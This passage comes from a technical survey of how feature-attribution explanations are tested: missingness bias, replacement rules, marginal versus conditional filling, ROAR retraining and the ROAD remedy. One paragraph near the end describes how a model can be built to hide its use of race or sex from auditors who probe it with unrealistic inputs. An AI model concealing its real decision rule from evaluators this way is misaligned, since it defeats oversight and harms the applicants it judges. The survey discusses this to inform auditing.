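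In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues say that importance scores based on unrestricted shuffling are flawed for this reason. One of them, Cynthia Rudin, had helped define model reliance, which also uses shuffling, in the 2018 paper by Fisher and colleagues. They propose three alternatives, including a conditional version of model reliance, and report that these reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

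### Missingness bias

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed how much the substitute matters in practice. The researchers removed squares of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the squares black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they left the removed squares out. They could do this because a vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set, so it can run on fewer patches than usual.

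When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares resembles a crossword puzzle, so these predictions were reasonable for the altered image but revealed little about the original object. Even with only a quarter of the image blacked out, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to its content. They call this distortion missingness bias. ViT-S's predictions, however, stayed spread across the classes, and when one changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

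They then ran an omission test on four rankings of the patches: a LIME explanation of the network under test, a LIME explanation of an identical network trained from a different random start, an explanation of the other type of network, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, removing the top-ranked patches changed the predictions about equally fast for all four. The drop was large even for the random ranking, so a large drop was no evidence that a ranking was right. On ViT-S, removing patches ranked highest by the network's own explanation caused the most changes, followed by those ranked highest by the explanation of the separately trained copy. The other two rankings caused few changes.

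The black squares had also distorted the explanations. Jain and colleagues generated LIME explanations with eight replacement colours and compared the top patches for each of the 28 pairs. For ResNet-50, explanations of the same prediction made with different colours agreed barely more than random ones would.

The problem persists in more recent work. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classifies as containing a tumour. When they black out irrelevant parts, the answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking:

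bias = Σ q(class) × ln[q(class)/p(class)]

where p is the share of clean inputs that the model puts in a class and q is the share of masked inputs. If a model predicts a tumour for half of the clean scans and for 20% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 × ln(0.4) + 0.8 × ln(1.6) = 0.19. It is 0 if the shares stay the same. This measure detects a general drift towards "healthy", but it can miss errors in both directions. A model that guessed at random in the right proportions would have a bias of 0.

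Leaving features out corrected the bias for ViT-S, but it does not always do so. XGBoost, a widely used method for tables, has a built-in way of handling blank cells. On two of the three medical tables that Sridhar and colleagues tested, this handling produced more bias than filling the cells with averages.

### Does another filling solve the problem?

Using a filling other than black squares may not solve the problem, because the choice of filling can change how attribution methods rank. Picard and colleagues compared 11 replacement rules for images, including noise, constant colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and changes that preserve some of the image's frequencies. They calculated deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods, using more than 2,000 photographs and a ResNet-50, and found that the ranking depended heavily on the rule. Møller and colleagues had found the same ranking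 under noise, zeros and blur, but they compared only three methods.

The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. This is because a deletion curve gets most of its area near the start, while the class probability is still high and few pixels are gone. A good insertion curve rises after the first few pixels return, so it gets much of its area while most of the picture is still filler. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how quickly each attribution's pixel order brings the image closer to the training images.

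*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) had made a similar point about pixel flipping. Isolated pixels contribute to the decline in the output, so the decline cannot be attributed to lost information alone.

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes the feature's information but keeps the image similar to those the network was trained on. They found that the existing replacement rules that removed more information also made the images less like the training images. For an image made entirely of replacement values, the network should give every class about the same probability, but with most of the rules it predicted one class with high confidence.

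A second model can fill the gap with something plausible, but this can give a correct explanation a bad score. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an attribution correctly ranks the snow first. When the experimenter removes the snow, the generator fills the gap based on the rest of the picture and produces new snow. The classifier still predicts a husky, so the attribution gets a bad score. If the experimenter removes the dog instead, the generator may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for the class. Picard and colleagues conclude that a filling should not depend on the image it goes into.

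They propose a filler made separately for each network. They start with an image that has the frequencies of ordinary photographs and adjust it until the values entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. This filler achieved a better trade-off than the fixed rules, but that result follows partly from how they measured the removal of information. They used the strength of the network's final outputs, which are weak when the values entering the last layer are near zero. Even if a full image of the filler is neutral, a piece of it may not be neutral in the middle of a photograph.

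### Why an unfamiliar input matters for one fixed model

Hase and colleagues argue that, for a single trained model, the drop is undoubtedly caused by the experimenter replacing some features, which changed the prediction. They therefore do not accept, in its usual form, the complaint that strange inputs make it impossible to tell whether a drop comes from missing information or from the strangeness. The question of what the model would have predicted if such inputs had been familiar is about a different model, with different training data.

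Hase and colleagues base their own objection on what people expect from an explanation. Readers who are told that a word was important expect to find out how the model has learned to treat that word as evidence. But the model's response to an input unlike any in its training data depends not only on that data but also on the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's choice of settings. When these other factors influence an importance score, the explanation gives readers a different kind of information from what they expect. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

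One example is a BERT model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary as positive or negative. To find out how important a word is, a researcher replaces it with the mask token. The input is then the same mask token for every word, and no example in the dictionary contained one. Every importance score therefore depends on a prediction that the model could not have learned from the dictionary.

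Suppose two such models differ only in their random initial weights. Both give "superb" a 95% probability of being positive and "dreadful" a 95% probability of being negative. One gives the mask token a 50% probability of being positive, and the other gives it 90%. A word's importance is how much the probability of its predicted class falls when the mask token replaces it.

| Probability that the mask token is positive | Importance of "superb" | Importance of "dreadful" |
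|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The models match completely on both words, yet "superb" appears important in one and almost irrelevant in the other. Any omission test that used the mask token would include the same arbitrary prediction, which would therefore affect both the explanation and its grade.

The argument depends on a claim about readers that Hase and colleagues did not test with actual readers, and they acknowledge that different groups may read explanations differently. Some people do want to know how a model responds to the substitute, such as the engineer whose electrode may fail and read zero. But nobody sends mask tokens to a film-review classifier in ordinary use, so someone who wants to know how it classifies reviews has no reason to care how it responds to those tokens. The objection is hard to answer in that case.

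### One explanation, two verdicts

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how often changing the replacement rule changes the verdict on an explanation. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: judging the sentiment of short film reviews, judging the sentiment of long ones, identifying the topic of a news item, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The attributions came from attention weights and gradients.

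For each text they kept the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) that an attribution ranked highest and removed the rest. They then calculated how much of the original prediction survived:

retained share = (score with kept tokens − score with empty text)/(score with full text − score with empty text)

They did the same for 50 random token sets of equal size. The attribution's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats, so a win rate near 50% means that it does no better than chance. Because they removed the same number of tokens by the same rule each time, a drop that any heavy removal would cause does not count in the attribution's favour.

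One rule deleted the unselected tokens. The other replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that give away the answer. In the illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. An attribution selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so the retained share is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79, and the win rate is 92%. Replacing them instead produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which has a score of 0.61, a retained share of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

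The largest difference in the real results was for Llama 3.2 on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Attribution | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with filling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |

When the removed tokens are simply deleted, attention does slightly better than gradients, and both do far better than chance. If the tokens are filled in instead, gradients do as well as before, but attention does worse than choosing tokens at random. A researcher who tested only deletion or only filling would miss this difference.

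Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. Changing the rule moved attention across this threshold in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. Some of these changes were modest, such as one from 57.0% to 51.1%, and a different threshold would have given a different count. In the other 23 combinations the verdict stayed the same. For example, the Qwen model's win rates on the sentence task were 77.3% and 77.5%. The choice of rule therefore sometimes changes the verdict, though it usually did not here, and testing with only one rule cannot show when it does.

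Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but the filling gave higher ones for most models on long film reviews, so no rule was always stricter. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, while the filling at least preserves its length.

Comparing against random sets also exposed failures that raw scores hide. With deletion, attributions had win rates below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In one review that called a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, the gradients of Llama 3.1 ranked the word "a" first and ignored the adjectives, and this selection did worse than every random set. But several of the 18 win rates were between 48% and 50%, which is better described as no different from chance.

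In a separate comparison, Basu and Chakraborty removed whole steps from the written reasoning of larger models. For Llama-70B on a set of common-sense questions, the comprehensiveness score was 0.95 out of 1, but the win rate was 19% because removing random steps usually did more damage.

### Remedies and their costs

Comparing an attribution with random sets of tokens is the simplest way to avoid mistaking general damage for evidence that the attribution is correct. With 50 random sets, the comparison takes about 50 times as much computation as a single score. Basu and Chakraborty needed about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one graphics card, but they have not shown that the method is practical for models with 70 billion parameters or more. The random sets also match the attribution only in the number of tokens removed. If the attribution keeps a run of neighbouring words and the random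 sets keep scattered ones, the attribution may score better because the text it leaves is more readable.

Using two replacement rules gives some protection against the quirks of either. Basu and Chakraborty regard agreement between the rules as strong evidence and disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Agreement is less convincing if both rules share a fault. A text such as "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive", so a model may respond oddly to both. Words filled in from other texts can also hint at the answer. In a check of 490 texts, 3.7% contained words that should have been excluded, although this made no significant difference to the win rates.

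A more thorough remedy is to include altered inputs in the training data. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every text, with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On masked texts, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement rules.

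This training also lowered the best comprehensiveness score that a random search could find on every dataset in the main results, by up to 24 points. A standard model looks easier to explain because strange inputs can more easily push it to extreme confidence, and Hase and colleagues warn against preferring standard models for this reason. They claim only that the model's response to masks now also reflects something learned from data, not that the training removes all influence of the random initial weights. The main limitation is that the model has to be trained this way before it goes into use. The method doesn't help an auditor who has a finished model, and an explanation of a specially trained copy may not apply to the original.

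In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) use such a copy only for the test. They fine-tune it (briefly continue its training) on inputs with random parts removed. They then remove a random selection of the features that an attribution ranks highest, never removing more of the input than they removed in fine-tuning. Using one copy for all attributions takes less compute than training a new model for each, and it prevents a particular attribution's masks from leaking class information into the training.

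To check the method, they started with a reasonable attribution and replaced more and more of it with noise. Noisier versions should cause smaller drops, so a correct test would produce a rank correlation of −1 between noise and drop. The table gives the results for ResNet models on the image collections CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with two attribution methods. Partial removal means removing randomly selected top features without fine-tuning.

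| Images and attribution | Ordinary removal | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the second row, the ordinary test mostly ranked the attributions backwards, giving better scores to noisier ones, while F-Fidelity ranked them mostly in the right order. In the other three rows, partial removal was enough, so fine-tuning added nothing to these totals. On a set of short film reviews with an older type of language network, the ordinary test already scored −1.00. Unfamiliar inputs therefore caused a serious problem for some images but no visible one for those reviews.

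Basu and Chakraborty object that fine-tuning tests whether the explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered inputs, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model in actual use. Hase and colleagues make the same point about separate evaluation models in general. The objection is right in principle, but its importance depends on how much fine-tuning changes the way the model handles normal inputs.

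Sridhar and colleagues propose a lighter correction that does not change the model. They multiply its raw class scores by a matrix and add a constant to each result. They choose the matrix and constants so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the clean input as often as possible. For a model with two classes, this requires only 2² + 2 = 6 numbers. The correction often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked better on the brain scans.

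One weakness of the correction as a basis for omission tests is that it is designed to restore the original answer even when the mask covers the evidence for it. If a mask hides the whole tumour, "healthy" is a sensible prediction, but the correction treats it as an error. With so few numbers, it cannot correct predictions image by image, but it can shift predictions in general towards classes whose evidence is missing. It also needs the model's raw scores, which some companies do not provide to users of their language models.

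The tests that Huang and Chan examined remove words at random, partly to avoid strange inputs. However, each random draw still sets the whole representation of some words to zero, so the individual inputs are almost as strange. Huang and Chan also offer a variant that calculates the attention weights on the original text and keeps them fixed, so that removing words can change the output without changing the attention weights. This isolates one effect of the substitution, but the network no longer runs normally.

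### Filling in from the marginal or the conditional distribution

Instead of one substitute, an experimenter can average over many realistic values. There are two ways to draw them. Marginal filling takes the missing values from the whole population, whatever the features that are still present. Conditional filling takes them only from cases that match the present features. To replace the debt of someone who earns 15,000 euros, marginal filling uses the debts of all borrowers, and conditional filling uses those of borrowers with a similar record. If x_S stands for the actual values of the features that are present, the average outputs are

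marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional filling are equivalent only when the features are independent of each other. Shuffling one column is a form of marginal filling, and a generator that paints snow around a husky approximates conditional filling.

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with two features, x1 and x2, that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model outputs x1 and ignores x2. Suppose the input to explain is x1 = x2 = 1.

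| Features present | Output with marginal filling | Output with conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two filling methods differ only in the third row. With marginal filling, x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0.5. With conditional filling, x2 = 1 implies that x1 = 1, so the output is 1. The Shapley value of x2 is therefore ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 with marginal filling and ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 with conditional filling. Conditional filling gives x2 as much credit as x1, although the model never uses x2.

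An ordinary omission test goes wrong in another way. If the experimenter removes x1 and fills it in conditionally, x2 determines the missing value, so the output stays at 1 and the only feature the model uses gets an importance of 0. With marginal filling, the output falls to 0.5 when x1 is removed and stays at 1 when x2 is removed, which is correct for a model that uses only x1.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal filling is the right choice for explaining an algorithm, because it calculates the effect of setting one input and leaving the others unchanged. Conditional filling also uses the statistical relationship between x1 and x2. The researchers who made Shapley values popular in machine learning had defined them with conditional filling, then used marginal filling as an easier approximation. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the approximation was better than the definition,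 and efforts to approximate the definition more closely were a mistake.

Chen and colleagues see a use for both, favouring marginal filling in their loan example and conditional filling in their gene example. They also trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using records of 25,535 people. Marginal filling gave no credit to body mass index, which was not an input, but conditional filling gave it some because it is correlated with features the model uses.

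That is an error if the question is what the model calculates. It may be informative if the question is whether a model depends indirectly on a characteristic its designers left out, such as race, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of correlations can also reveal this. In their gene example, another way to spread credit was to use a type of linear model that shares weight among correlated genes. Its explanations respected the correlations even with marginal filling.

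Conditional filling is also hard to carry out. A table with 20 columns has more than a million possible sets of present features, and each set needs its own conditional distribution. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that existing software calculates conditional importance scores without reliable confidence intervals, and provides a method for calculating them. Marginal filling needs only a sample of the data and may also be easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which analysts rated a version that fills in every missing feature independently as the clearest, even though it creates the most unrealistic combinations.

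The two sides disagree over those combinations. In the example with two equal features, a model that outputs x1 and a model that outputs x2 give the same answer for every case that can occur. Conditional filling treats them alike, but marginal filling gives all the credit to x1 in one and to x2 in the other, because it tries inputs such as x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. The difference matters to someone who might edit one input. But both models fit the training data equally well, so which one the algorithm learns may depend on its random start. Hase and colleagues' objection to mask tokens therefore applies to marginal filling as well.

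A dishonest designer can exploit the same freedom. Sridhar and colleagues cite work showing that a model can conceal its use of race or gender from explanations that rely on altered inputs. For example, a bank's program could check whether an application looks realistic, and use the applicant's sex if it does and only income if it does not. An auditor who tested the program mostly on impossible combinations of features would find that income determined the output, even though the program used sex to decide real applications.

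## Retraining the model after removal

A more drastic remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to remove the features, train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy. Grey patches are familiar to the new model because they were in its training data. But the test then measures the accuracy of the new model, not the one being explained.

### The ROAR procedure

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known retraining test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to separate the effect of missing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The test has four steps.

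1. Train a network and calculate an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average value of each colour channel. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
3. Train a new network from a random start on each altered training set. Do this five times, because results vary between runs.
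4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the altered test set. A lower accuracy counts as a better attribution.

Hooker and colleagues applied this to 18 attribution methods, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of bird photographs and a set of food photographs. They added two rankings that don't depend on the network, one random and one from a Sobel filter, which marks edges.

The strongest argument for retraining came from the random ranking. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the original network's accuracy was 0.5%, but networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the remaining pixels, but the original network could not use it. A steep fall in a fixed network's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the removed pixels held information missing from the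 others.

Hooker and colleagues reported that three common attribution methods did no better than the random ranking. These were the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The only clear successes were SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared attributions over noisy copies of an image, and the closely related VarGrad. The table gives some of the ImageNet accuracies after retraining. Its last column comes from a reversed test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so a higher number is better in that column.

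| Ranking | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with gradients | 11.1% | 63.3% |

The two columns lead to nearly opposite conclusions. The three common methods beat the random ranking when judged by the pixels they rank highest, and SmoothGrad-Squared does not. Hooker and colleagues gave this reversed test little weight because most methods scored within a narrow range on it. But removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the bottom 10%, so the 11.1% result is mainly evidence that SmoothGrad-Squared is very good at finding pixels useless to a new network.

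ROAR is still in use. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for the change in the data, though the computation needed for retraining has kept applications small. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that when half the pixels are removed from small colour photographs using its new method, accuracy after retraining falls to about 30%, lower than with competing methods. The paper concludes that the method best identifies the features essential to "the model's decision-making process". That conclusion is about the original model, but the 30% accuracy belongs to a new model trained after the pixels were removed.

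### A different model and a different question

Suppose x1 and x2 always equal the target y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x3 is an independent coin toss. A model outputs x1 and ignores the other two features. A correct attribution gives all the credit to x1.

| Features removed | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| x1 | 50% | 100% |
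| x2 | 100% | 100% |
| x1 and x3 | 50% | 100% |
| x1 and x2 | 50% | 50% |

Removing x1 ruins the original model's accuracy, but a new model trained without x1 learns to use x2 and is always right. The last column would be the same if the original model had used x2 and ignored x1. ROAR therefore gives the same score whether an explanation ranks x1 or x2 higher, even though only one of them affects the original model's output.

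A random ranking can even beat a correct one by causing a larger drop in accuracy. The order x1, x3, x2 is correct for this model because the model ignores x2 and x3. After the first two features in that order are removed, retrained accuracy is still 100%. Removing two of the three features at random eliminates both copies a third of the time and gives an average accuracy of 83%.

Hooker and colleagues warn that a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one when a model ignores some of its inputs and those inputs are redundant. They advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining. In the example, if x2 and x3 are blanked first, removing x1 lowers accuracy to 50%, as it should. But the experimenter then has to know which inputs the model ignores, which is part of what the attribution was supposed to reveal. Hooker and colleagues consider the precaution unnecessary for deep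 networks, where every input can contribute to the output. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reply that learning theory does not guarantee that a trained model uses all the relevant features, or uses them in proportion to their value.

ROAR can also give a better score to a wrong attribution when the features are not copies. Suppose x1 predicts y with 84% accuracy and x2 with 69%, and a bank's old model uses only x2 because x1 was not available when the bank built it. If an attribution correctly ranks x2 first, ROAR removes x2, and a new model trained on x1 reaches 84%. If an attribution wrongly ranks x1 first, ROAR removes x1, and the new model reaches only 69%. The wrong attribution gets the better score because ROAR rewards lower accuracy after removal.

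Fisher and colleagues use the term "algorithm reliance" for the difference between models trained with and without a feature, to distinguish it from "model reliance". Algorithm reliance depends on both the data and the algorithm, and it is sometimes what someone wants to know. A bank deciding whether to keep paying for a column of data should care how well it could predict without that column, not how well its present model would perform with the column left blank.

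For tabular data, statisticians recommend retraining for this reason and because it avoids rows with impossible combinations of values. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (later retitled *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*), simulated data with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. (This is Giles Hooker; Sara Hooker led the work on ROAR.) For random forests and neural networks, ordinary permutation importance ranked these two above three other features with equally large effects on the target. When they trained a new model after dropping or shuffling a feature, the two correlated features fell in the ranking.

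Retraining lowers the measured importance of correlated features, and Hooker and Mentch show why for linear models. After retraining, a feature's importance is roughly its squared weight times the variance of the part of it that the other features cannot predict. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, that part is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance, so each gets about a fifth of the importance it would have if they were uncorrelated. A feature that is an exact copy of another gets zero importance. Hooker and Mentch call this a compensation effect, and they suggest removing pairs of features together and retraining to detect it.

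One of the alternatives from Borgonovo and colleagues avoids impossible rows without retraining the model. It predicts each borrower's debt from the other columns, shuffles only the prediction errors and adds them back to the predictions. Converting each column to a normal distribution first keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. However, like conditional filling, this method gives x1 a score of zero if x2 is an exact copy of it, even when the model uses only x1.

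### ROAR's check on artificial data

To show that ROAR works, Hooker and colleagues tested it on artificial data where they knew which features were informative. Each case has 16 features, which they generated as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

with y = 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here z is the hidden signal, η is a disturbance that all the features share, and ε is separate noise for each feature. The lists a and d contain one number per feature. Only the first four numbers in a differ from zero, so only four features carry information about y. Hooker and colleagues drew d at random, so the disturbance reaches all 16.

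"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" reports an experiment with a linear model in which features were removed in the worst order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. The paper concludes that the test without retraining made a completely incorrect ranking look correct, and that ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) showed the ranking was wrong.

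The formula supports a different reading, which Hooker and colleagues do not discuss. The disturbance is typically about ten times as large as the signal, so a model has to cancel it to find z. The twelve uninformative features contain the disturbance and almost nothing else, which makes them suppressors. A model fitted to all 16 features will use them. The original model's accuracy fell because the model did depend on these twelve features.

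To see how large the effect can be, let a be 1 for each informative feature, and let d be 1 for every feature except the fourth, where it is −1. The best linear model gives the first three informative features a weight of 0.875 and the fourth a weight of 1.125. It gives each of the other twelve features a weight of −0.125 to subtract the disturbance.

| Features left | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after retraining |
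|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 85% | 85% |
| The 4 informative ones | 58% | 83% |
| The 12 others | 50% | 50% |

Without the twelve suppressors, the original model performs little better than guessing. A new model recovers almost all of the lost performance because the fourth feature contains the disturbance with the opposite sign, so combining the informative features can cancel it. Both columns are correct, but the middle one shows how much the original model relies on the suppressors, while the last one shows how well a model can predict from the remaining data.

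Hooker and colleagues assumed that importance means informativeness when they called the twelve features unimportant. Their check succeeds on that assumption, but it does not show that ROAR recovers what a model relies on. ROAR does not measure informativeness in general either, since removing the suppressor in the simplest example, x1 − x2, lowers performance by 16 points even with retraining. The twelve features looked unimportant in the check only because the model could use the informative ones instead.

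### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining also allows a network to learn to predict the class from the pattern of replaced pixels, or mask, because each image's mask depends on its own attribution. A fixed model largely avoids this problem.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so the experimenter greys out a patch on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A new network trained on these pictures sees no objects, but it can classify every picture correctly from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy therefore does not drop, and the attribution gets the worst possible score even though it marked exactly the right pixels.

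Rong and colleagues describe the effect with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which largely determines how accurate a new network can be. The first term on the right is the information that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, and the test should measure this term. The second term is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third is the information that the mask adds once the altered image is known, which is zero if the mask is plainly visible in that image.

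With two equally common classes, identifying the class takes 1 bit of information. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels add 0 bits and the mask contains 1 bit. The third term is 0 because the grey patch makes the mask visible, so the altered image contains 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the experimenter could fill the gap undetectably, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The new network would then have to guess, and the attribution would correctly get a good score.

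Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. A second small network identified the replaced pixels with almost no errors, so the masks were visible in the altered images too.

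Cai and colleagues identify a related leak that helps to explain why common attributions did worse than random. Integrated Gradients gives negative scores to features that count against the predicted class, and ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so those with negative scores remain. For example, handwritten ones and sevens share an upright stroke. The stroke gets a high score in a one, because it supports the prediction, and is removed. It may get a negative score in a seven, because it also suggests a one, and so remain. Only the sevens then have an upright stroke, so a new network can use it to recognise a seven with certainty, which was not possible before the removal.

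In their experiment on handwritten digits, a model retrained after removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients was still 97.0% accurate, compared with 78.6% after random removal. This attribution is very poor by ROAR's measure, but keeping only its top 10% of pixels gave 99.0% accuracy, against 78.6% for random pixels. Hooker and colleagues had found a hint of the same problem. When they squared the scores, so that pixels with large negative scores were also removed early, the common methods did slightly better than random.

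### ROAD

As a remedy, Rong and colleagues make the mask hard to see. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the averages.

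They used eight attributions on CIFAR-10 to check whether this made test results more consistent. The table gives the rank correlation between the order of the attributions in two versions of the test, where 1 means the order is the same.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Removing most relevant or least relevant pixels first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
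| With or without retraining, most relevant pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least relevant pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, which attribution looked best depended on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first. When they were replaced with averages of their neighbours, the two orders mostly gave the same ranking, and retraining made little difference. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one attribution took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

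Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement between the two removal orders may not be desirable, because an attribution can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. On a larger set of food photographs, replacing removed pixels with neighbour averages slightly reduced this agreement when the model was not retrained, as in ROAD. The method also depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, so Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) note in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that it works only for images.

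Park and colleagues describe another way to prevent the leak, called Eval-X, which trains the second network on images with a random half of the pixels masked. Random masks carry no information about the class, so the network doesn't learn to predict the class from their shape. Their own objection to ROAR and ROAD is that both methods either remove a pixel completely or leave it untouched. Suppose two classes differ in two pixels, by 1 in the first and 2 in the second, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. Accuracy falls only when both pixels are removed, so an attribution that ranks the pixel with the larger difference first gets the same score as one that ranks it second.

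### Why blurred attributions score better

ROAR scores also depend on whether the mask consists of scattered pixels or solid areas. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels at random from CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One removes scattered pixels, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same area. Neither method uses information about a model. The table gives accuracy after retraining.

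| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| One random rectangle | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

A network can infer much of what scattered pixels showed from their neighbours, but removing a large rectangle may hide the whole bird. The rectangle therefore gets a far better ROAR score than the scattered pixels, although neither explains anything about the network. An attribution that marks large connected areas can beat the usual random baseline in the same way, without identifying anything that the network used. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels that were more spread out.

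Song and colleagues also prove that a ROAR score can improve while an attribution loses all its information about the model. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing an attribution without using the model cannot add information about the model. Blurring, for example, can only preserve or lose that information.

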